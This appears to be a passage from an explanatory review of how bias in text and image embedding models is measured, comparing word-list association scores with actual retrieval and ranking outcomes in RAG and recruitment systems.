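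Across 114 analyses of this general kind, association scores and retrieval results had an average rank correlation of 0.83. Some agreement is built in, because both are computed from the same cosines and the words used for the score belong to the same lexicon as the words retrieved. The correlation was just as high, at 0.84, when the images showed objects, animals and scenes instead of social groups. Ghate and colleagues reply that the method does not guarantee this result, since the correlations differed between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, they ranged from 0.51 for Asian men to 0.86 for White women.

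The correlations also compare items within a group. A photograph with a more negative score retrieves more negative words than another photograph of the same group, but this does not establish how well the score predicts the gap between groups. The study still supports part of the objection, because it shows that a word-list score can predict retrieval well when the system ranks by the same vectors and the list resembles what the system retrieves.

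In many products, retrieval is only the first stage. Retrieval-augmented generation, for example, passes the retrieved documents to a language model, which writes the answer. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked questions that either a man or a woman could answer, such as who is a famous singer. They measured the embedding model's bias on the document it ranked first for each question, as the share about women minus the share about men. By fine-tuning the embedding model, they produced 20 versions with different biases and connected each to six language models. The bias of the answers changed roughly in a straight line:

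bias of answers = s × bias of retrieved documents + bias of the language model + other influences

If the sensitivity s is 0.5, raising the retrieval bias from −0.2 to +0.2 raises the bias of the answers by 0.2. Sensitivity differed between language models and was higher for gender than for political slant. Some systems gave balanced answers only when the embedding model favoured women, so neutral retrieval would not have made those systems neutral overall.

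Other rankers do not use cosines. Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality*, used a model that reads a biography and job advertisement together and outputs a relevance score. They write that aligning the embeddings of men and women often leaves a gap in how well the system serves them, but they did not test such a method. Training their ranker to prefer neutrally worded advertisements raised its neutrality score from 0.738 to 0.821, while the gap in ranking quality between men and women went from 0.117 to 0.124. Reordering the top ten advertisements by neutrality reduced the gap to 0.065.

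### The actual query and the actual document

When a program ranks applicants by the cosine between the job description and each résumé, the objection holds for that cosine. The cosine is then part of how the program treats applicants, so no further evidence is needed that the system uses it. A score computed with the same embedding model from word lists, or from any other texts, is different evidence because the system never compares those texts.

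*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), an audit of recruitment embeddings, calculates the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each profession and treats a lower value as more bias. But a recruitment program compares biographies with jobs, so this measure may not match the program's rankings. Suppose the job is (1, 0), a man's biography is (0.8, 0.6) and a woman's is (0.8, −0.6). The biographies have a cosine of only 0.28 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.8 with the job. If the woman's biography is instead (0.6, 0.8), the biographies have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, but hers has a cosine of 0.6 with the job and his has 0.8. The first case is more biased by the audit's measure, although the program would rank the woman lower only in the second.

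The measure also depends on how the vectors are distributed in the space. Fine-tuning one model to imitate another's outputs lowered its average score from 0.776 to 0.599, but the change was unstable and sometimes reversed after Yadav centred the vectors or removed their dominant directions. An initial significance test gave a p-value near zero for a difference of 0.0046 because it treated up to 290 million overlapping pairs of biographies as independent.

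A single score per model also cannot reflect the wording of a query. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, ran a small retrieval test in which a neutral query was closer to passages about men than to passages about women. With the same model and documents, adding a phrase to the query meant to remove the gender bias made passages about women the closest.

Word-list scores remain useful for choosing which groups and queries to test first. But anyone who can compute them on an embedding model can also use that model to rank matched résumés against real job descriptions and count how many from each group pass the cut-off.
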